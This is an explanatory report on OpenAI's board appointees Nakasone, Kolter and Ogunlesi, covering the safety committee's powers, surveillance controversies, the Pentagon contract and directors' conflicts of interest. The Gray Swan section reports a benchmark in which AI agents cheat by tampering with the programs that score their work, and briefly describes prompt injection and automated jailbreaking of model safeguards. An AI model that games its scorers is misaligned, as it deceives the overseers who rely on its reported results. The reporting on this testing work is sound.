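# Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi on OpenAI's board

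## From the November 2023 crisis to Paul Nakasone's appointment in June 2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity and is still controlled by one. The charity, legally OpenAI, Inc. and now known as the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit), had the organisation's only board until October 2025. Its directors are responsible for its mission, not for investors' returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Three people joined the board between June 2024 and January 2025: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service; Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor.

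Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi joined a board that was being rebuilt. In November 2023 the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Five days after his dismissal Altman was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The crisis showed that the board had real legal power over the business, but that directors who used it against a popular chief executive could lose their seats.

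An interim board of three took over: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora and the only director kept from the old board. After an outside investigation, OpenAI declared its "full confidence" in Altman, according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI (2024) returned Altman to the board and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. None of the seven directors had made a career in computer security or AI safety research.

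### A safety committee with power only to recommend

In May 2024, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its best-known safety group, the Superalignment team, which was less than a year old and worked on making very capable AI systems follow their makers' intended goals. OpenAI dissolved the team. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products".

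On 28 May, less than ten days after the team's end, the board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee was to review the company's procedures, whereas the team had done research, so it was not in practice the replacement that some press reports took it for. It had 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's "processes and safeguards" and would then report to the full board, after which OpenAI would publish an update on whatever the board adopted (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could initially only make recommendations, and it gained the power to hold back a model later.

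The committee's other weak point was its membership. Taylor chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman and five employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Altman and people who worked under him thus held six of the nine seats. Morris said at the time that Altman's place on the committee could draw scrutiny, given what Leike had just said. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, was less concerned. He told Bajwa and Sriram of Reuters that the committee completed OpenAI's shift to a commercial entity and should help "streamline product development while maintaining accountability".

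OpenAI also named two former government officials as outside advisers. John Carlin had worked at the Department of Justice. Rob Joyce had been the NSA's director of cybersecurity and was already advising OpenAI on security. The committee thus had access to a senior NSA veteran sixteen days before Nakasone, the agency's former director, joined it.

### Nakasone's record in government

Nakasone spent 37 years in public service, most of it as an Army officer, with postings in South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan. He helped create US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, and was leading its Army branch when President Trump chose him in 2018 to head both Cyber Command and the NSA. Early in those posts he set up the "Russia Small Group", a joint team from the two organisations that worked against Russian interference in American elections, according to Fast Company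 Middle East. He kept both posts under President Biden and retired in February 2024, having led Cyber Command longer than anyone else. He then became founding director of a national defence institute at Vanderbilt University. He also became a research professor of engineering there and special adviser to the chancellor, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors*.

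Nakasone spent much of his last year in office defending a surveillance law, which makes that year the most important for the argument that followed. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect the emails, texts and other communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. When one of those foreigners writes to an American, the government collects the American's side of the exchange too, which is the main complaint about the law. Nakasone called the law "irreplaceable" in a January 2023 speech, which NSA's *GEN Nakasone Engages in FISA Section 702 Forum* (2023) summarised. That December, when the law was close to expiring, he described it as "the most important authority that we utilize day in, day out" and said that a lapse would be disastrous, Federal Times (2023) reported. He wrote an op-ed for renewal before leaving the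 agency, and Congress renewed the law in April 2024, as *Former Head of NSA Joins OpenAI Board* notes. In retirement he argued for the law again in The Cipher Brief's *Avoiding Another 9/11*.

In a letter of 11 December 2023 to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, Nakasone confirmed that the NSA bought Americans' internet records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Wyden published the letter in January 2024 and called the practice unlawful. The agency replied that the records were valuable for national security, that it used them sparingly and that it took steps to minimise what it held on Americans, according to Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024). The records were metadata, which show connections but not the content of messages, and some could come from devices inside the United States. Nakasone wrote that the NSA did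 not buy location data from phones known to be in use in the country, as Nextgov's *NSA illegally purchases Americans’ internet data without a warrant, senator says* (2024) reported.

### The appointment and the reaction

OpenAI (2024) announced on 13 June that Nakasone had joined the board and would, as a "first priority", join the SSC. The company said it chose him to help protect its training supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere). It also said it wanted to learn how AI could help detect and answer cyberattacks, for instance on hospitals, schools and banks. Nakasone said that OpenAI's mission "aligns closely with my own values and experience in public service".

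A week before Nakasone's appointment, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, said on a podcast that he had warned the board in 2023 that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to keep a foreign government from stealing its technology. A Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, presented this complaint and a public letter calling for sweeping changes to the company's practices as background to the appointment.

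Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's surveillance files in 2013, responded the next morning. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote on X. He saw only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the choice "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He offered no evidence of an arrangement between OpenAI and the agency. He had already attacked the company in April 2023 for keeping its training data and models secret, as Roytburg (2024) recalled in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had a different reason for suspicion. He expected the biggest application of AI to be "mass population surveillance", according to TweakTown's *Edward Snowden warns public about OpenAI after it appointed an NSA director*.

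Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) and said that nobody in the security community was more respected. Wyden's complaint five months earlier had been about the NSA's purchases, not OpenAI.

Critics and admirers argued about whether Nakasone's appointment signalled closeness to the US government, whether it created a channel for surveillance, and whether it made OpenAI more secure. The evidence on these three questions differs a good deal, and more has emerged since 2024.

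### Closeness to the state

This claim is the easiest to support. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI was building a more sophisticated operation in Washington and presenting American AI firms as a bulwark against China. Nakasone had made a similar argument to the newspaper, saying he wanted American companies to lead in "the disruptive technology of this century". In early 2025 he told The Record, in *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, that OpenAI's was the only board he had really wanted to join after government, because he thought the company so important to the future of the nation and of democracies. His appointment had a precedent in the industry, since Keith Alexander, who had held the same two commands, sat on Amazon's board.

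This shift began before Nakasone joined the board. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, five months before he arrived, and Joyce was advising the company by May. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said in June 2024 that the company still forbade customers to use its tools to "develop or use weapons", and that the policy change allowed work such as disaster relief and support for veterans.

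The relationship became much closer on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Hours earlier, the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic, a rival AI company, as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that its models would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Altman spent part of the weekend defending the deal on X and conceded that the "optics don't look good", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.

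OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or take other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules. As further safeguards, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, so that nobody can load them onto a drone, keeps its own safety filters in place, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It claims the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. The published extracts do not repeat the ban on developing or using weapons that Bourgeois had cited in 2024.

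There is no public evidence that Nakasone proposed, negotiated or voted on the classified contract, though as a former NSA director on the board he may well have had opinions about it. OpenAI's account of the contract does not mention him, and Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) describes no role for him in the negotiations. The article does report that he criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic at an Aspen Institute conference in California on 2 March 2026. He said "this is not a supply chain risk" and that the government needed Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers as partners. OpenAI had taken the same position on the supply chain risk label.

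On 2 November 2026 OpenAI named its next prominent recruit from the defence establishment, Dan Driscoll, to a new post as senior counselor for national security modernization. Driscoll, who had been secretary of the Army until September, is an adviser to management, not a director. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that his main task is to help American allies use AI, and that the post builds on Daybreak, a cyber defence programme that OpenAI has opened to Ukraine and pitched to American utilities. Driscoll had left the Pentagon after months of tension with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. In the report summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters did not say whom he reports to at OpenAI or which projects he will work on.

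### A channel for surveillance

Close ties between OpenAI and the NSA would not be enough to prove Snowden's charge. The charge could mean that OpenAI passes its users' conversations to the NSA, or that the agency uses OpenAI's models to analyze what it collects by other means. No public evidence ties Nakasone to either activity.

The critics' evidence about users' conversations comes only from Nakasone's record before he joined OpenAI's board. He defended Section 702 and confirmed the purchases of metadata, so it is fair to infer that he considers such collection legitimate, but not that he arranged any at OpenAI. The government would not need him to, because under Section 702 officials can serve a directive on an American communications provider, which must comply whoever sits on its board. Nakasone also told The Record in early 2025 that he had no relationship with the government at that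 time because he was in a cooling-off period, though this is his own account and such periods end.

Green's worry that AI will be used for surveillance has stronger support, some of it from Nakasone himself. In the same interview, he described how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and then, by his account, used large language models to pick out particular people from the data they had gathered. He expected American intelligence to benefit too, especially in translating and analyzing foreign languages, which the NSA does on a large scale.

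OpenAI came closest to answering when it added a passage to the Pentagon contract on 2 March 2026, after the backlash. The passage forbids deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", including through the purchase of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Such purchases are very close to the practice Nakasone had confirmed to Wyden, although it is debatable whether internet metadata always counts as identifiable. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract and would need a new one to do so.

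If the department keeps to those terms, they rule out what Americans had most reason to fear, but outsiders cannot check them. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) pointed out that the full contract is unpublished, that the parties negotiated its safeguards hastily and without congressional oversight, and that nothing in it prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Snowden had written of every person on earth, and most of them are foreign nationals. Their only protection is the exclusion of the intelligence agencies, which a further agreement could remove.

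At the Aspen conference, Nakasone said that surveillance powers have to conform to the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the relevant presidential orders, which is nearly the same list as in OpenAI's contract. He added that lawmakers should think harder about how to monitor military AI, and that the public has to be able to trust the NSA to act "by the letter of the law". Snowden and Wyden object to what existing law, or the agency's reading of it, already permits, so a promise of lawful use will satisfy only people who trust Section 702.

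The NSA has since moved closer to the AI companies in another way. In August 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies took part. Testing a model is different from reading its users' conversations, and the programme is open to the whole industry, so little can be inferred from it about one director of one company.

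### Stronger security

Nobody seriously disputed that Nakasone knew how states break into networks and how to keep them out. Warner's praise is informed because his committee oversaw the NSA, but for the same reason he was not a detached specialist. Nakasone told The Record in general terms that he brought the perspective of someone who had run the largest element of US intelligence, sat in meetings with national security leaders and managed big organisations. He thought that OpenAI had done "a very good job" of making sure that the models it released were safe and well tested, though as a committee member he was assessing work he helped to oversee. He also thought that people were only beginning to consider AI's effects on jobs, medicine and education. OpenAI has not attributed any particular security measure to him, so the claim that he made the company safer from theft is plausible but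 unproven.

Nakasone's expertise also addressed only half of the criticism that OpenAI faced in the spring of 2024. It was relevant to Aschenbrenner's complaint about theft, but a career in network defence is not much preparation for judging Leike's complaint that the company put products ahead of making its own models safe. The committee later gained members whose work was closer to model safety. Kolter now chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

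Nakasone has spoken often about OpenAI's other stated reason, the use of AI for cyber defence, and has changed his mind about it. He left the NSA convinced that AI would chiefly help attackers. By early 2025 he thought "the jury's out", having seen it do better in defence than in attack during the 2024 elections. In October 2026, still on the board, he told a security conference that there was now a "defender's window", a period in which adversaries have yet to turn AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure, and he wanted defenders to hurry. When he took command in 2018, he said, intruders needed hours to move from the first computer they broke into to the rest of a network; by 2025 the average was 29 minutes, as Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*. The advice may be sound, but he has an interest in giving it, because OpenAI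 promotes AI for cyber defence through Daybreak and he also sits on the board of WitnessAI, an AI security company, as Fitzgerald (2026) mentions in *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone*.

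## Zico Kolter and the powers of the safety committee, August 2024 to October 2025

On 8 August 2024, eight weeks after Nakasone's appointment, OpenAI added Zico Kolter, an expert in AI models, to its board. Kolter ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had worked for 12 years. He had also been chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai and then chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering group, according to OpenAI (2024). He joined the SSC immediately. In a statement published in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, he said he looked forward to sharing his expertise on "AI safety and robustness".

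Robustness here means a network's ability to keep behaving properly when someone is trying to make it fail. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel a copy in which some pixels have been changed too slightly to see. Testing many altered copies cannot prove that the classifier is robust, because an attacker may find one that the testers missed. OpenAI credits Kolter with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no alteration within stated limits can change the network's answer. The proof does not cover alterations outside those limits.

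Kolter also worked on building hard constraints into networks by having one layer solve an optimisation problem, so that its output must obey a rule, such as a physical limit. In 2023 his team showed that automated techniques could get past the safeguards of existing language models. That result is the closest to the committee's work, because the case for releasing a powerful model often depends on safeguards against misuse.

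OpenAI listed "alignment", the field of the disbanded Superalignment team, among Kolter's main subjects. *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, questioned this. The post mentioned secondhand praise for Kolter's views on robustness, but reported finding no statements or work by him on alignment or extreme risks. Unlike Altman, Kolter had also not signed the "CAIS letter", a one-sentence statement of 2023 from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

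One person's unsuccessful search is weak evidence of what Kolter believed, but it does suggest that his appointment did not fully replace the expertise OpenAI lost with the Superalignment team. Kolter did not reply under the post. The closest he came to an answer was in an interview with the Associated Press fifteen months later. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes him on "the explosion of capabilities, the explosion of risks". His examples were agents that leak data by accident, the theft of model weights, help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and harm to users' mental health. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said. None of the published examples was a model that escapes human control.

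### Gray Swan

Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that attacks AI models to test their safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the connection when it appointed him, but described him only as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Datadog's 2025 speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*, gives both titles and lists him as chair of the SSC. The difference matters because a founder usually owns part of the company. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and co-founded Gray Swan, had chosen to divest, according to a comment under the LessWrong post.

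Gray Swan sells to the kind of company Kolter helps oversee. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises automated attacks, hand-picked human testers and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", but names no customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the firm among the outside testers of a leading model, alongside the better-known evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

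It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever paid Gray Swan, or whether Kolter recuses himself when the safety committee he chairs considers outside testing. OpenAI's announcement of his appointment did not address either point. If OpenAI is a customer, Kolter probably has a financial interest in a firm that depends partly on the goodwill of the managers he oversees. Even if it is not, he reviews test results from testers that compete with his firm.

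The connection became more conspicuous on 1 December 2026, when Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least of 20 models, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Three more OpenAI models came next, then two from Anthropic at 4.1% each, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

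The tracker's front page presents the evaluations as independent and does not mention Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board. The page links to an independence policy, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The firm may disclose the tie there, but a reader who looks only at the scores will not see it. TechCrunch interviewed Kolter for the launch as Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist. Its report did not mention his OpenAI post either, judging by the Ukrainian translation in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

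There is no sign that the connection affected the scores. Gray Swan told TechCrunch that it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control of the results. OpenAI also does not lead every ranking. Google's newest models did best on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and Anthropic's were close behind. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which means outsiders cannot fully repeat the tests and have to trust the firm. That is a good reason to state Kolter's position next to any ranking that includes OpenAI.

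### The reform of September 2024

On 16 September 2024, less than six weeks after Kolter became a director, OpenAI published the results of the safety committee's 90-day review and changed its membership and powers. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the employees who had served on the committee left it. The committee had previously only made recommendations, but it would now, "along with the full board", have the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

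The reformed committee was the first of five recommendations that OpenAI adopted. The company also undertook to:

- strengthen security, with tighter divisions of internal information and more staff on watch around the clock;
- explain more of its safety work in public;
- arrange more testing by outsiders, including the American and British AI safety institutes;
- combine its safety rules into one framework, with defined criteria for launching a model, which the committee would approve.

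Much of this built on work already under way. The single framework was a bigger change for the committee because it gave members a say in the general rules as well as in particular launches.

OpenAI called the new committee "independent". It was independent of management, since nobody on it now worked for Altman, but not of the board. All four members were directors, and they shared their authority over launches with the other directors, including Altman. They relied on "company leadership" to brief them on safety evaluations, although OpenAI promised them regular contact with its safety and security teams. The announcement did not mention the committee having its own staff.

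By then the committee had reviewed one important launch, of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The committee examined the criteria for release and the test results. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September, so the review presumably took place while Altman was still on the committee. The company did not disclose whether the committee had asked for any changes.

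### The October 2025 restructuring

The committee's powers then became part of a larger negotiation over OpenAI's structure. OpenAI's commercial arm capped investors' profits, and in 2024 OpenAI set out to turn it into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change it, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. It created OpenAI Group PBC (the company), removed the profit caps and gave the nonprofit a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, with more shares to come if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, according to Obsolete's *The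 End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The nonprofit also holds a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI now had two boards, and every director except Kolter sat on both.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both attached conditions, which are set out in the 2025 agreements. These are a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum deal with the safety committee.

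**Paragraph 8: considering only the mission**

OpenAI's charter must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, although directors of a PBC may balance its public purpose against shareholders' returns on most others. The rule also covers everything that SSC members decide in that role. Obsolete reported that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped to organise opposition to the restructuring, counted this among its "silver linings". But someone still has to decide whether a question is about safety, and a director who thinks that rapid progress benefits humanity can cite the mission in favour of a release.

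**Paragraph 9: approval by contract**

The committee stays within the nonprofit and keeps the powers that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written consent of 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the reform. OpenAI has not published the consent, and the memorandum quotes only a phrase about "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the businesses it controls.

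The restructuring left the safety committee in the nonprofit, with no automatic authority inside a company that had its own board. OpenAI therefore promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This looks stronger than the power to delay launches that OpenAI had announced in 2024, because a launch would need the committee's agreement rather than going ahead unless the committee objected. But the right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI had described that practice only in outline. The parties had not yet signed the contract when they agreed the memorandum, which requires them to show it to the attorney general but not to the public.

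Paragraph 10 of the memorandum requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit and not of the company, and names Kolter as the first to serve on these terms. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety. If managers keep a problem from those directors, the paragraph does not entitle him to hear about it. In October 2025 the other three members of the committee sat on both boards, so they also had duties to the company.

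**Paragraph 11: stopping a release that meets the thresholds.** The committee may require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company ordinarily uses those thresholds to decide whether to launch a model. In early 2025, for instance, it could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but does not need his consent.

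Delaware's conditions appear to be much the same as California's, based on the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They include the rule about the mission, the chair's position and the power to halt a release even if the thresholds allow it. The announcement does not mention a contractual approval right, but it is a summary, and the statement itself may contain more. The notice requirement it describes covers "significant changes in corporate governance" in general, whereas California's memorandum specifically covers the committee's authority.

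Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described these as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but the memorandum allows the committee to require a delay. Kolter may have been speaking loosely, or describing how the committee prefers to work.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose that, after the restructuring, OpenAI wants to release a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Its staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several departments, assesses the risk and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI has described this stage publicly. Suppose also that the group finds the model within the thresholds and the managers want to launch it.

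The managers then brief the committee. Kolter may already know something from the company's board papers. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised briefings on "major model releases" but did not define "major" or set a deadline. Any rule about how early the briefing must come, or about the committee's right to order further tests, would have to be in the consent or the contract, both unpublished. O'Brien reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice as chair and was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff". Without staff, the members would have to judge the model largely from what the company chose to show them.

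Next the committee decides. If three of the four original members doubt the safeguards, the consent presumably determines whether three votes are enough. If they are, the committee can rely on the published text of paragraph 11 to demand better safeguards or hold the model back, even though the model met the thresholds. The contract determines whether the company would have had to wait for approval even if the committee had stayed silent.

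The committee's power is clearest when a model is about to be released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company's staff can use a model before any customer does. The committee oversees the processes for developing and deploying models, and it can require "mitigation measures", which might include halting testing or internal use. But the memorandum expressly mentions halting only a "release".

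If the contract implements the memorandum's terms, neither the company's managers nor the company's board can overrule the committee. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes further and says the committee makes the final decision on new models. That may be true in practice, but the published documents do not rule out a reversal by the nonprofit's full board. OpenAI's 2024 announcement described the committee as exercising its authority "along with" that board, which had granted the committee's powers by its own consent and could presumably amend that consent after notifying California. Five of the nonprofit's nine directors in October 2025, including Altman, were not on the committee, and they could have reversed its decisions if the unpublished rules allow the full board to do so by majority vote.

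They would not have been free to do it for money, because the nonprofit's directors owe legal duties to its mission. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, argued that these duties give the attorneys general a continuing means of enforcement, according to Obsolete. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but its attorney general would first have to learn what had happened. His office can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, but the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report individual safety committee decisions or their reversal. The public has even less information. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential.

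## Adebayo Ogunlesi's appointment in January 2025 and the dispute over independence

On 14 January 2025, OpenAI added Adebayo Ogunlesi as the tenth member of its nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2025). He was 71 and ran Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), a private equity firm that invests in airports, ports and energy projects.

Ogunlesi began his career as a lawyer, clerking for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and practising at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. He then spent 23 years at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, where he headed investment banking worldwide from 2002 to 2004, and left to found GIP with partners in 2006. By 2025 GIP managed more than $100 billion, including stakes in Gatwick airport and the Port of Melbourne. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, had bought it in 2024 for $12.5 billion, Tong of Reuters reported. Ogunlesi stayed on as GIP's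 chief executive and sits on BlackRock's board and its global executive committee, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Adebayo Ogunlesi*. He had also been Goldman Sachs's lead director, the most senior of the bank's outside directors.

OpenAI wanted Ogunlesi for his knowledge of corporate finance and infrastructure, and Tong reported that he would advise the company on getting access to the infrastructure it needs to develop AI. Nine months later, Altman put OpenAI's financial commitments for the next few years at $1.4 trillion, much of it for data centres and chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Neither Nakasone nor Kolter had raised money on anything like that scale.

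Nakasone and Kolter joined the safety committee as soon as they joined the board. OpenAI did not name Ogunlesi to any committee when it announced his appointment, and he is not among the safety committee members it has named since. He may sit on one of the company's own committees, but OpenAI had not disclosed their members as of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring.

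### The data-centre fund

In 2024 Ogunlesi led the creation of a $30 billion fund, run by GIP and BlackRock, to invest in data centres and the power they need. McKay noted in *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, at the time of the appointment, that the fund's backers included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit, and Nvidia has large deals with OpenAI. Ogunlesi's partners in the fund therefore include one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders and one of its main suppliers.

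On the public evidence, Ogunlesi has a stake in the sector, but his firm has no documented deal with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reviewed each director's outside interests and, for Ogunlesi, cited only the fund. An undisclosed contract with OpenAI could still exist, since private funds do not have to publish their contracts.

A stake in the sector can still affect a director's judgement. The fund does better when demand for data centres and electricity is high, and OpenAI is one of the largest sources of that demand. If the board votes to build faster, data centre owners gain, even those that never rent to OpenAI, though the effect on any one fund is small. Ogunlesi may also sincerely think that building faster serves the mission.

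OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras involved a more direct conflict. When OpenAI agreed to the $20 billion deal, about two months after the 2025 agreements, two of its directors, Altman and D'Angelo, and its president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares in Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under those agreements.

### The independence test in the 2025 agreements

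Paragraph 15 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, which is easy to check. They must also have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", and the company's board decides whether a director meets this requirement.

The wording is strict, because even an interest that could compromise a director disqualifies them, but the directors apply it themselves. The memorandum sets no dollar or percentage limit, does not require the board to publish its findings, and does not specify whether a director must leave the room while colleagues discuss their case. The New York Stock Exchange also leaves the final judgement to boards but adds some fixed limits. For example, a listed company may not count a director as independent if the director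 works for a business whose trade with the company exceeds the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue.

Paragraph 16 adds "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies, along with three committees of the company's board: Audit & Risk, Compensation, and Nominating & Governance. Only independent directors may sit on them, so if paragraph 15 is applied generously to find a director independent, that director also becomes eligible for the committees that would normally supervise conflicts.

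Paragraph 21 requires annual training for everyone who serves on both boards, so that they understand that their duties are to the mission and "not to private or other interests". The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. The training may help a director notice a conflict, but it does not require anyone to sell an investment or abstain from a vote.

### If OpenAI rented from Ogunlesi's fund

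In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If OpenAI signed a similar lease with a developer partly owned by the GIP fund, it would pay rent for years, and some of that rent would reach the fund. Ogunlesi would then be a director of the tenant while running a firm with a share in the landlord.

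What should happen next depends mostly on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI said in March 2024 that it had strengthened the policy, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not disclosed the details.

The policy would first have to define an interest. If the definition covers only a director's own money, Ogunlesi might not have to declare the lease, depending on how GIP pays him. Extending it to everything his employer holds would require him to declare an interest in many of OpenAI's suppliers, because BlackRock's clients own shares in most large listed companies. A sensible policy would fall between the two and require him to declare the lease.

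The Audit & Risk Committee would usually decide what Ogunlesi may then do, though the memorandum does not assign that decision. At a minimum, he would abstain from the final vote. That might not be enough, because OpenAI recruited him for his advice on this kind of project. If he had helped draw up the requirements or had seen what rival landlords were offering, he could have affected the result well before the vote. A stricter policy would keep him out of the discussions and withhold the papers from him, but OpenAI would lose his expertise where it was most useful.

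The board would also have to decide whether Ogunlesi was still independent. It could reasonably find that one lease is too small to sway a senior executive of BlackRock. If it found otherwise, he would have to give up any seat on the three committees, and the company would have one fewer director counting towards its independent majority.

Very little in the 2025 agreements would bring the lease to anyone else's attention. The rule that directors may consider only the mission applies to safety and security issues, so it would not cover an ordinary lease. The nonprofit must approve a sale of the company's material assets, but the memorandum does not list leases or purchases among the decisions that need its consent or require notice to the attorney general. Ogunlesi would still owe the company a duty of loyalty under Delaware law, and a court could review the deal if somebody sued.

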